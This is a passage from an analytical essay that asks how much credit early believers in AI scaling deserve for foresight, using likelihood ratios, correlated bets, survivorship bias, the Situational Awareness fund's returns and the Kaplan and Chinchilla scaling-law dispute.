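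There is no reason to think that the believers chose scaling for this purpose, but sincere conviction leads to the same set of answers as gambling does. A person who is sure that scaling works will predict better text, better code, higher exam scores and more investment, and will be right or wrong about nearly all of them together. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on predictions made at different dates and covering several separate periods, so that no single event decides the results for more than one period. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from different years, but the same fact about neural networks contributed to all three.

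### When believers learn from one another

The formula applies to people as well as to questions. If ten people were right about scaling and the correlation between them is 0.7, they count as only 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation will be high if they got the idea from the same source, and to some extent they did. Both Amodei and Gwern drew on Sutskever, and Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI.

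The people whose forecasts now get attention still have ties to one another. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a personal blog post, Varun (2026) points out that Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI, is married to Amodei's chief of staff and shares office space with Patel, who has interviewed both Amodei and Aschenbrenner at length. Varun treats Aschenbrenner's opinions as probably typical of a small group of committed believers. These ties make it unwise to treat agreement within the group as independent confirmation. They don't prove that anyone borrowed an opinion, since people also seek out others who already agree with them.

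Some of the believers had evidence of their own. Amodei had seen larger networks do better at speech recognition, and Gwern changed his mind about diminishing returns after GPT-3. Anyone could check the curves that Kaplan and colleagues published. A person who simply trusted Sutskever in 2018 still deserves some credit, because most experts advised the opposite. But that is skill at choosing whom to follow, and it helps next time only if the same leader is right again. Sutskever and Amodei now disagree about how far scaling alone will go, so having followed both of them to the right answer about GPT-4 doesn't help in choosing between them.

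### What Aschenbrenner's returns add

Investment gains look like a separate kind of evidence, because an investor usually profits by knowing something that prices do not yet reflect. The best-known case is Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner launched in 2024 and named after his essay. According to Varun, it returned 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025. It then returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

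The fund lost roughly $35 billion in the second half of July 2026. Citing coverage of the fund's letter to investors, Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the fund finished the third quarter down 65% after fees but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. A dollar invested at the start of the year had grown to $5.39 by the end of June, then fell to $1.89 by the end of September. A dollar invested at the beginning of July fell to 35 cents. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* adds that these results exclude a further fall in AI stocks in October.

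The fund held many positions in different industries, but they rested on one expectation and lost money together. It owned shares in companies that build data centres and make chips, and it had bet that the shares of software firms such as Salesforce and Intuit would fall. Within two weeks, The Free Press reports, most of its favoured AI stocks dropped by more than 30% and the software shares rose by a similar amount. The fund had borrowed heavily, so its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a much larger investment firm.

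If an investor holds twenty equal, independent positions, the formula above gives a typical portfolio swing 22% as large as that of a single position. If the positions have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the swing is 90% as large, or four times what an investor who assumed independence would have planned for.

The gains also overlap with the rest of the believers' record. Fortune (2025) called the fund essentially the financial-market expression of a faith in human-level AI, and said OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own versions of the same bet. The overlap is partly direct, because Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment before it listed on the stock market. The same rise in Anthropic's value made Amodei look right about scaling and Aschenbrenner look right about investing.

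The fund's returns add some evidence, because share prices record what other investors believed at the time and can't be revised from memory, as Amodei may have revised his even odds. But the size of both the gain and the loss depended heavily on how much the fund borrowed. The Decoder notes that the building boom Aschenbrenner had predicted was going ahead even as his fund collapsed. The crash is therefore weak evidence against his view of AI, just as the 439% gain was weak evidence for it. Admirers who blame the loss on borrowing should not credit the whole gain to foresight. In the letter that reported the loss, Aschenbrenner told investors to expect superintelligence in 2028, a forecast that neither the gain nor the loss tested.

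### A trend that could have broken

Believers can answer much of this well by pointing out that scaling had to work again with each larger and more expensive model, whereas Dev's pump, trough and cattle all followed from a single drilling. At each stage, informed people gave reasons why scaling was about to stop working.

Suppose a sceptic thinks the trend has a 30% chance of breaking with each tenfold rise in compute. Compute rose tenfold roughly four times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so the sceptic's probability that the trend would hold throughout is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. If a believer was certain it would hold, the likelihood ratio in the believer's favour is 1 / 0.24, or about 4. Few people were certain, though. For a believer who gave it even odds, as Amodei remembers doing, the ratio is about 2.

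| Sceptic's chance of a break per tenfold rise | Chance that four rises succeed | Likelihood ratio for a certain believer | For a believer at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 24% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 6% | 16 | 8 |
| 70% | 0.8% | 123 | 62 |

The result depends almost entirely on how sceptical the sceptic was. Against someone who saw a 10% risk of a break at each step, Amodei's even odds were too cautious, and he comes out slightly behind. The 5% chance assumed for the field in the previous section implies a 53% risk at each step, which is very pessimistic. Few sceptics wrote down a number. A sceptic like LeCun could accept that loss would keep falling and still call language models a dead end, so further falls hardly count against him.

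A sceptic who starts by expecting a 30% risk should lower that estimate after each success. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the risk and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. This person gives the first rise a one in two chance of success, and after each success the chance for the next rise goes up, to two in three, then three in four, then four in five. The chance of four successes in a row is then one in five, so a believer who was certain of success gains a ratio of 5, much as before. But the first success doubles the believer's odds, while the fourth multiplies them by only 1.25. In this model the correlation between steps is one third, and four steps count as exactly two bets.

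A more ambitious version of the reply is that the correlation was itself a successful forecast. The believers said that one recipe would improve many abilities together. Gwern attributed to DeepMind the view that researchers would need to find separate algorithms, roughly one brain function at a time. Someone who held that view strictly might have given each of five abilities an independent 30% chance of arriving through scale alone, and so a chance of about 1 in 400 that all five would. If a believer gave the joint result even odds, the likelihood ratio is about 200 in the believer's favor, so the five successes do count as separate evidence against the strict view.

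This is a fair point, and the effective-number formula misses it because it takes the correlation as given for both sides. But the ratio is this large only if the opponent completely ruled out a shared cause. If the opponent had allowed a 5% chance that the believers were right about it, the ratio would drop from about 200 to about 18. That is still a substantial win, but it is credit for one idea. It doesn't grow with each new ability that improves, because nearly everyone now expects abilities to improve together.

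### What exact forecasts earn

Predicting how much a model's loss will fall is harder than predicting that it will fall. Suppose a rival expects GPT-4's loss to fall by somewhere between 0 and 40%, with every value equally likely. A forecaster who predicts only a fall gains nothing over this rival, who also expects one. But if the forecaster gives an 80% chance to a particular range two percentage points wide, to which the rival gives 5%, a result in that range favors the forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 16.

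OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss from far smaller models was of this kind, and it counts against sceptics who expected the curve to bend. But OpenAI was also building the model whose loss it forecast, an advantage that ordinary forecasters lack. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that a large focus of the project was a system "that scales predictably". Part of the forecast's accuracy therefore reflects OpenAI's skill in engineering a predictable system.

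Exam scores are harder to predict. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster with no access to OpenAI's data tried to predict its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The forecaster guessed how much compute OpenAI had used, applied published scaling laws to estimate the loss, and converted that loss into a score using a straight line fitted to earlier models. The prediction was 79.4%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

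The forecaster called this fairly accurate, with an error of about 8%. A critic objected that near the top of a scale, the comparison should be between failures. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong. GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast overestimated its failures by about 50%. The forecaster replied that students with 91% and 99% both get an A. The critic answered that a 99% chance of landing an aeroplane safely sounds close to 99.99999%, but at 99% dozens of aeroplanes would crash every hour.

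The critic has the stronger argument, because an error rate is a better measure of what a nearly perfect system can do. Comparing the forecast with a simple guess is even more informative. The best MMLU score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, so a guess that GPT-4 would only match the record would have been 11.2 points too low, while the forecast was 7 points too low. Using scaling laws therefore removed a little over a third of the error. That was a real improvement, and the forecast erred on the side of caution, but the forecaster also underestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of about four and did not expect it to accept images. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August, so funding and chips were no longer in doubt.

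Schaeffer and colleagues explain why predicting exam scores from loss is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Larger models usually give the right answer more probability, and on one set of science questions this probability tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. But a model's choice also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the model now gets the question wrong. When the researchers compared the right answer's probability with those of the available alternatives, only about 40% of the questions still tracked compute closely. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

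Scores could have disappointed even while loss fell as predicted, so their rise was a partly separate success, and the correlation between the two is below 1. But believers deserve extra credit for that success only if they said something about scores beforehand. The outside forecaster did, but most of the people now famous for believing in scaling predicted that models would get much better, and the fall in loss was nearly enough on its own to make that happen.

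### How far the answer goes

The reply shows that the believers won more than a single bet. The trend's survival through four tenfold rises was worth about two independent tests against a sceptic who was willing to learn, and the arrival of so many abilities together was strong evidence against the view that each would need its own algorithm. These two pieces of evidence overlap, because the abilities would not have arrived if the curve had broken early, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would again treat dependent successes as independent. Two or three bets seems a fair count, rather than the twenty or more that a list of successes suggests.

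Some forecasters also deserve more credit than others. The team that predicted GPT-4's loss deserves more than people who said only that larger models would be better, and anyone who started betting on scaling after GPT-3 missed the earlier steps, which provided most of the evidence. To deserve much more credit, any of them would have to be right about something that would have turned out the same even if the loss curve had flattened or a war over chips had broken out.

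## How survivorship shapes who is credited with foresight

Suppose 30 rival AI research programmes each have an independent 5% chance of a spectacular win, and no leader knows anything the others don't. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so there is a 79% chance that at least one wins. A winner's backers will look prescient, because they can point to essays from years earlier arguing that their approach would work. The leaders of the other programmes wrote such essays too, but hardly anyone goes back to read them.

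This is survivorship, the distortion caused by seeing successes but not failures. It also misleads people about what makes someone succeed. Sutskever said conviction was the missing ingredient once data and compute existed, and the people who won with scaling certainly had it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, a 2021 article, uses a diagram to show how looking only at successes can lead to false conclusions about the traits behind them. If 20 of the 30 leaders had total conviction and it made no difference to who won, about two in three winners would still have it.

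### What selection changes in the calculation

Hearing of a forecaster through their success is not in itself a reason to discount them. Suppose three of the 30 leaders have an edge that gives them a 40% chance of winning, while the other 27 have a 5% chance. On average the three produce 1.2 wins and the 27 produce 1.35, so the chance that a given winner has an edge is 1.2 / 2.55, or 47%. The likelihood ratio is 8 (40% / 5%) whether we picked the leader beforehand or found the name on a list of winners, because the name is on the list only as a result of the win, which the ratio already includes.

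The starting probability, however, has to come from all 30 leaders. Someone who thinks Amodei is probably an exceptional forecaster because everyone says so, and then multiplies the odds by 8 because scaling worked, counts the success twice, since his reputation already reflects it. Starting from even odds would give a probability of 89%, instead of the 47% that comes from assuming three of the 30 leaders are exceptional forecasters.

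The record also has to include the misses. In the earlier example, reliable forecasters were right on 80% of their bold calls and unreliable ones on 10%. An unreliable forecaster who makes ten independent bold calls has a 65% chance of at least one hit, so knowing only that someone had a famous success in ten attempts is weak evidence that they are reliable.

| What we know of the record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being reliable, starting from 10% |
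|---|---|---|
| One bold call, a hit | 8 | 47% |
| Two hits, one miss | 14 | 61% |
| One hit, one miss | 1.8 | 16% |
| One hit, two misses | 0.4 | 4% |
| At least one hit in ten calls | 1.5 | 15% |

One forgotten failed forecast weakens the case for a forecaster's foresight more than most admirers would expect. The table's scoring is harsh, though, because a forecast that came true a year late counts the same as one that was wrong altogether.

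### Why bold forecasters collect hits

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model to explain why unreliable forecasters make more bold calls, which the earlier discussion of their work assumed. According to NYU Stern's summary, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, and most such predictions come from people who overreact.

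An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the success scores of new products are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a product that scores above 2 is a hit. About one product in 44 is a hit. Forecasters see a signal equal to the product's true score plus a random error with the same spread. Half the variation in the signal is then noise, so the best forecast is half the signal, which is what a careful forecaster predicts. An excitable forecaster predicts the full signal.

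| | Careful | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Products forecast to be hits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Real hits foreseen | 6% | 64% |
| Forecast hits that come true | 61% | 18% |

The excitable forecaster is no more accurate than someone who predicts 0 every time, yet correctly predicts ten times as many hits as the careful forecaster. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular hit is ten times as likely to be excitable as careful. But a careful forecaster's prediction of a hit deserves far more trust than an excitable one's.

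Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in laboratory experiments with people. Those whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, according to the introduction to an interview with Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Denrell thought the wild bets in the experiments came from personality traits, including a tolerance for risk and for standing apart from others.

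The field data came from economists who forecast interest rates and inflation for the Wall Street Journal between mid-2002 and mid-2005. Denrell chose them because, unlike television pundits, they had no incentive to exaggerate. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

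According to a critic at Daily Speculations, a website about markets, Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. They measured how often forecasters made extreme forecasts when the outcome was also that far from the average, and found a correlation of 0.53 between this measure and a forecaster's average error. The critic objects that three years of data is very little, and that people who often stray from the average will naturally have larger errors.

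The complaint about the data is fair, especially since forecasts of inflation and interest rates over one short period are correlated. The other complaint mostly restates the finding. People who often make bold forecasts do have both more extreme hits and larger errors, which is why their hits are a poor guide to their accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in error, so some bold forecasters may also be good.

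The effect doesn't depend on personality, either. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and an "extremist" who had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). Lerch and colleagues also compared statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was most accurate over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the most extreme tenth of the quarters.

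As a remedy, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends scoring every case, grouping them by what people forecast and then checking how often it happened. For AI, that means finding everyone who confidently predicted a breakthrough in the 2010s, whatever they expected to cause it, and counting how many of the predicted breakthroughs happened.

### Were the believers overreacting?

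Denrell and Fang's argument applies only to people whose forecasts were more extreme than their evidence warranted, and believers and sceptics disagree about whether the forecasts behind the scaling bet were. Denrell makes an exception for Nate Silver, who called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election. Silver had weighed the polls carefully and wasn't going boldly against the crowd.

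Denrell also argues that people who thought the Beatles would fail were probably being sensible, given what anyone knew at the time. A sceptic could defend the field's doubts about scaling in 2017 in the same way, since the believers had some results in speech recognition, a few more from other areas, and a strong hunch.

This defence works better against some believers than others. Amodei remembers giving scaling even odds in 2019. That was far from the consensus, but a forecast counts as extreme here only if it goes far beyond the evidence, and giving even odds that a trend which had held so far would continue hardly does that. Anyone who was certain in 2017 is more open to the charge of extreme forecasting. Once Kaplan and colleagues had published curves spanning eight orders of magnitude, expecting the next model to improve was no longer bold.

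Lerch and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasts about American and world events. It found that experts who "know one big thing" tended to make overly extreme predictions, and that those with more media attention tended to be less accurate. This is a general reason to be suspicious of believers in the scaling hypothesis, which is clearly one big thing. But Tetlock's result is an average over many experts, and people who know one big thing do well when it happens to be the thing that matters. To judge whether the believers were careful or excitable, we need to look at other forecasters and at the believers' other forecasts.

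### The other bets of the 2010s

In 2020 Gwern wrote that the rise of deep learning was easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". In 2010 it would have been hard to tell who the right people were, because several groups of capable people were equally sure of other predictions.

DeepMind bet heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and trained its programs on games. When its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, reinforcement learning looked like a better route to general AI than predicting text. Gwern thought in 2020 that DeepMind's plan of working through the brain's abilities piece by piece would probably take another decade or two. OpenAI also bet on games and robots, training agents to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to manipulate objects, but it closed its robotics team in 2021. Amodei's "Big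 Blob of Compute" covered games and robotics too, so language was the first part of a wider bet to succeed. Reinforcement learning later became important in training language models to reason, so DeepMind's bet partly succeeded.

Brain simulation did worse. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. The European Union backed his Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, though it produced brain atlases and other research tools. Much like the founders of OpenAI, Markram had a theory, a lot of money and a career at stake.

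Forecasts about driverless cars were even more confident. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so such forecasts were right about the technology but gave too early a date.

A list of famous failures is itself subject to survivorship. Many smaller programmes left almost no trace, so nobody can say whether there were ten bets or a hundred. If each bet had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% with ten bets and over 99% with a hundred.

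The pool should also include earlier forecasters who reasoned from the growth of computing power. Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well, including its earlier stage, which put affordable machines between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s. Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated from trends in computing power and has long expected human-level AI by 2029. But Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, finds Kurzweil 7% accurate on the same predictions for which his admirers claim 86%, and notes that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that human lifespans would be unbounded by 2011.

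Differences in taste between graders can't explain a gap between 7% and 86%, and anyone who wants to use Kurzweil's record would have to grade the predictions again. Even so, his misses matter for Moravec's method, because if we credit Moravec for extending a curve, we also have to count the other people who did so and were wrong. The scaling laws are better supported than Kurzweil's curves because they came from experiments in which researchers varied compute and measured the result.

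### Winning because the chips fit

Some of the winners' luck was in the hardware. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran it slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to suit the arithmetic that neural networks need. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student working with Sutskever, used two graphics cards to train the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. According to Gwern, the cards had a list price of $500 each.

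On this view, people who kept working on neural networks through the 1990s were proved right partly because demand for better video game graphics funded the chips that neural networks needed. Another approach might have succeeded if a different industry had paid for different chips. Nobody knows how good the losing ideas were, because nobody could afford to test them at scale.

The hardware lottery argument has less force against people who made their bet around 2017. The chips were on sale by then, and believers in scaling argued partly that researchers should choose methods that could use them. Amodei's list of what mattered, for example, included a training objective that could scale. Recognising early which method the hardware favoured took judgement, even though it was luck that the hardware favoured it. The argument therefore reduces the credit due to early advocates of neural networks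 more than it reduces Amodei's. It also weakens the case that scaling's success shows intelligence to be simple units at great scale, because we have seen only one kind of method tested with this much compute.

### What the credited forecasters got wrong

Gwern's essay is famous for what it got right, but some of its predictions were clearly wrong. He thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", much less start an arms race in scaling, but they did both. Further down he asked whether GPT-3 would set off such a race, and an editor's note added in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." He also described OpenAI's competitors as too set in their ways to try to overtake it until it was too late, but Google's Gemini models are now among the best. He suspected that Chinese AI was overestimated, though he called it a question mark, and companies such as DeepSeek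 have since become serious competitors.

In each of these misses, Gwern was right about what larger models would do but misjudged how companies would respond. He may have reasoned from the months after GPT-3, when none of OpenAI's rivals published anything close to its size. He was also more cautious about forecasting what models would be able to do than his admirers remember. When asked what a hypothetical GPT-4 would be able to do, he said he didn't know.

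Other people who expected rapid progress did badly on forecasts with a date. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about that year. Ten were false or probably false, one was partly correct, and one was correct. Nine of the ten failures were too optimistic:

- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human.
- Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
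- Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, expected AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident.
- One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score the article found was about 37%.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year.

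The collection is a convenience sample, so it is no more a fair sample of believers than GPT-4 is of their bets. According to the article, people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. One of the failed predictions was also close. A forecaster expected an openly released model about as capable as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek released a model with similar scores one quarter later. A sceptic who had expected no such model for years would have been much further off.

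A forecast that is too early is still a miss when people need an accurate date, as they do for most decisions about careers, investment and policy. The sample gives some reason to trust these forecasters on the direction of progress and to add time to their dates, but twelve predictions are far too few to show how much time to add.

### The loudest sceptics

Survivorship affects critics too, because a forecaster can stay famous with an audience that doesn't check the forecasts. Luu examined Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across, and found that almost all of his claims that could be checked by then were wrong. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron described Meta as a dying company and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron also called Google's target of 500 million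 users for its Gemini assistant so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini went on to reach 750 million.

To avoid choosing only embarrassing cases, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking it to favour right or wrong ones. He then read the posts and removed predictions that were untestable or bound to come true. For example, he left out the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had counted it as a failure, but OpenAI did raise the money, and any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. The audit is still one person's grading of one writer, based on a sample chosen by a language model, and Luu expects it to contain mistakes. However, the Gemini and revenue figures would count against Zitron under any reasonable method.

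The security researcher Michał Zalewski, quoted by Luu, says such writers succeed because crisp, strong positions attract podcast invitations and followers, while "the market could go either way" attracts neither. He adds that the attention then pushes people towards more extreme positions. Failed forecasts need not end a career. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in 1968 and kept warning of catastrophe for another five decades. So the failed forecasts are often forgotten while the forecaster stays famous.

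Zitron is therefore a poor stand-in for sceptics in general. Luu recommends a less famous critic, who writes as whitequark and whose reasoning Luu considers sound even when he disagrees with it. Believers look far more prescient when compared with someone who all but ruled out progress than with a moderate doubter. Marcus and LeCun made narrower claims than Zitron did, and the believers have not beaten those claims by nearly as much.

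### Few, named in advance and committed

Believers have a good answer to much of the survivorship objection. Very few people backed scaling early, their names were known before the result, and they staked their careers on it. Gwern says everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Chance seems a weak explanation when the group is so small.

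Few people believed in scaling, but the chance that some group would seem to have foresight depends on how many groups were making equally bold bets, and there were at least several. Even if each of the 30 programmes in the opening example had only five backers, at least one of those groups would probably still have seemed to.

The names Gwern listed in 2020 are better evidence, because he chose Sutskever and Amodei before GPT-4 succeeded. This resembles the standard test for survivorship, which is to choose the winners in one period and see how they do in the next. Tetlock's superforecasters, people selected for an excellent measured record on mostly geopolitical questions, pass that test. About 70% of them kept their status from the first year to the second, according to Slate Star Codex, and the correlation in accuracy between years was 0.65. Sutskever and Amodei passed too when GPT-4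 succeeded, but their test was easier. Superforecasters faced new questions each year, whereas GPT-4 was a test of the same question about scaling with a larger model. Gwern also made his list after GPT-3, so it can't be used to fairly test their foresight about anything earlier.

People can stake their careers on only a few bets, and outsiders can usually find out how those bets turned out, which limits the number of hidden misses. The believers' records are therefore more complete than those of the economists in Denrell and Fang's study. But staking their careers doesn't show that the believers had an edge, since Markram staked his as well. OpenAI also had less to lose than it seemed. Gwern pointed out that it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods, so a long shot was its best strategy.

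The strongest part of the answer concerns what OpenAI did before it was rich, because success brings resources that can make the next success less informative. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) show this in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*. In one of their examples, well-resourced people succeed 70% of the time if they are highly capable and 59.5% of the time if they are not, so another success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Without resources, the figures are 50% and 20%, and the ratio is 2.5. Consistent with this, they found that Canadian hockey players who reached the top professional league without having been selected for the junior league scored more points and earned higher salaries than those who had been selected.

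OpenAI was an underdog only compared with Google, but it built GPT-2 before Microsoft invested billions. By 2023 it had enough money, staff and chips to make a good model much more likely, whoever was in charge. The early successes are therefore better evidence of judgement than the later ones, and only people who had committed to scaling by about 2019 can take credit for them.

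## Whether the believers were right for the reasons they gave

A forecaster has an edge only if the reasons for the forecast also explain its success. Suppose Dev predicts that a drill will strike water because the map shows a layer of clay. The drill does strike water, but the water comes from a cracked pipe that once fed a mill. Dev was right for a reason unrelated to the clay, so the village shouldn't consult him about the next hill.

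Some cases are less clear. Dev might have said the clay was ten metres down when it was actually forty. Or he might know from experience that wells in clay districts are usually wet, without knowing why. Scaling resembled both cases, because the believers got part of their recipe wrong and could not explain why the recipe worked.

### What Amodei saw between 2014 and 2017

Amodei's 2023 interview with Patel is the fullest account of a believer's reasons. Amodei had read Ray Kurzweil by 2005 and thought AI looked far away. Krizhevsky and Sutskever's image-recognition network changed his mind in 2012, and he left another field to join Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu. His job there was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and graphics chips. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and the results followed very consistent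 patterns.

Amodei at first thought this was specific to speech. Over the next few years he tried the same thing on other problems, and he recalls seeing the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample. Amodei thought that robot data was hard to collect, and that performance improved in the usual way within the data available. This might have been an excuse, since someone committed to a theory can always blame a failure on something missing. But others could test his explanation, because it implies that robots should improve as their data grows.

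Amodei already suspected that predicting text really well requires knowledge and reasoning, as Gwern later argued. His colleague Alec Radford's GPT-1 then convinced him about language. The model needed only a little further training to take on quite different language tasks, which Amodei described as "halfway to everywhere".

Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, tells a similar story about Dota. He said on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that OpenAI noticed the scaling hypothesis while working on the game and had not set out to prove it. The team started with 16 processor cores. It felt to Brockman as though every week they doubled the cores and the program became twice as good.

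Both men were recalling events after they knew the outcome. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the later interview, doubts that Amodei has rewritten his 2017 views to fit what happened. His advice in a 2023 interview to give models good data and enough room, and to keep the arithmetic stable, also matches several items on the list he says he wrote in 2017. But that interview, too, came after GPT-4. If the accounts are roughly accurate, they are good evidence of an edge, because the believers based their expectation that larger networks would do better at language on the success of larger networks in several different fields.

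### How much of it was beginner's luck?

Amodei also supplies much of the evidence for luck. He called his discovery at Baidu "almost like beginner's luck", and said that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random".

The first remark describes the luck of being in the right place. Baidu gave Amodei a measurable goal and the means to reach it by brute force, whereas a young academic has to produce ideas that seem new and clever, and adding layers to a network doesn't seem like one. The lab was a very good place to notice the pattern, and other people there noticed it too. In 2017, after Amodei had left, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published power laws relating error to the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues later cited that paper as perhaps the closest to their own.

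But many people were well placed to see the evidence. Patel pointed out that many researchers knew how well neural networks did at speech and games, but very few concluded that the same approach would lead to general intelligence. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had far more computing power than Amodei did. *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2019 email in which Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the work at OpenAI and Google.

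Amodei's remark about randomness is more troubling because it suggests survivorship bias. If many researchers have random obsessions, whoever happens to pick scaling will look like a visionary. Amodei did, however, test his idea outside speech before he staked much on it. A random obsession may explain why he ran the tests, but the results gave him a reason to keep believing in the idea.

So he was lucky in his position and had some skill in interpreting what he saw, and his mistakes help show what that skill covers. After GPT-3, he thought the model had learned most of what there was to learn about language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making models bigger. Pretraining turned out to have much further to go. He had also once pictured intelligence as a single scale, with the village idiot and Einstein so close together that a machine would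 pass both at almost the same time. Instead, models surpassed people at some tasks while remaining poor at others. He was right about a regularity he had measured but wrong about theories he had built on it, which is a reason to take his measurements more seriously than his view of where they lead.

### The wrong balance of size and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as compute grows, and advised developers how to divide compute between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The team found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and data as compute to the power 0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Amodei was one of the ten authors and guided the project.

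The field followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. A third model had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of the money. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in step:

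| Growth in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

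Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier error partly on the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every length of training. A model looks worse halfway through a long schedule than it would at the end of a short one, and this distorted the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models were very small.

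Later work partly disputes DeepMind's explanation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the discrepancy to the use of small models and to the decision not to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small network. It found no need for a separate schedule for each length of training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) independently reached overlapping conclusions and identified another cause, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training. DeepMind's correction was therefore right, but its explanation of why the old advice had failed seems incomplete.

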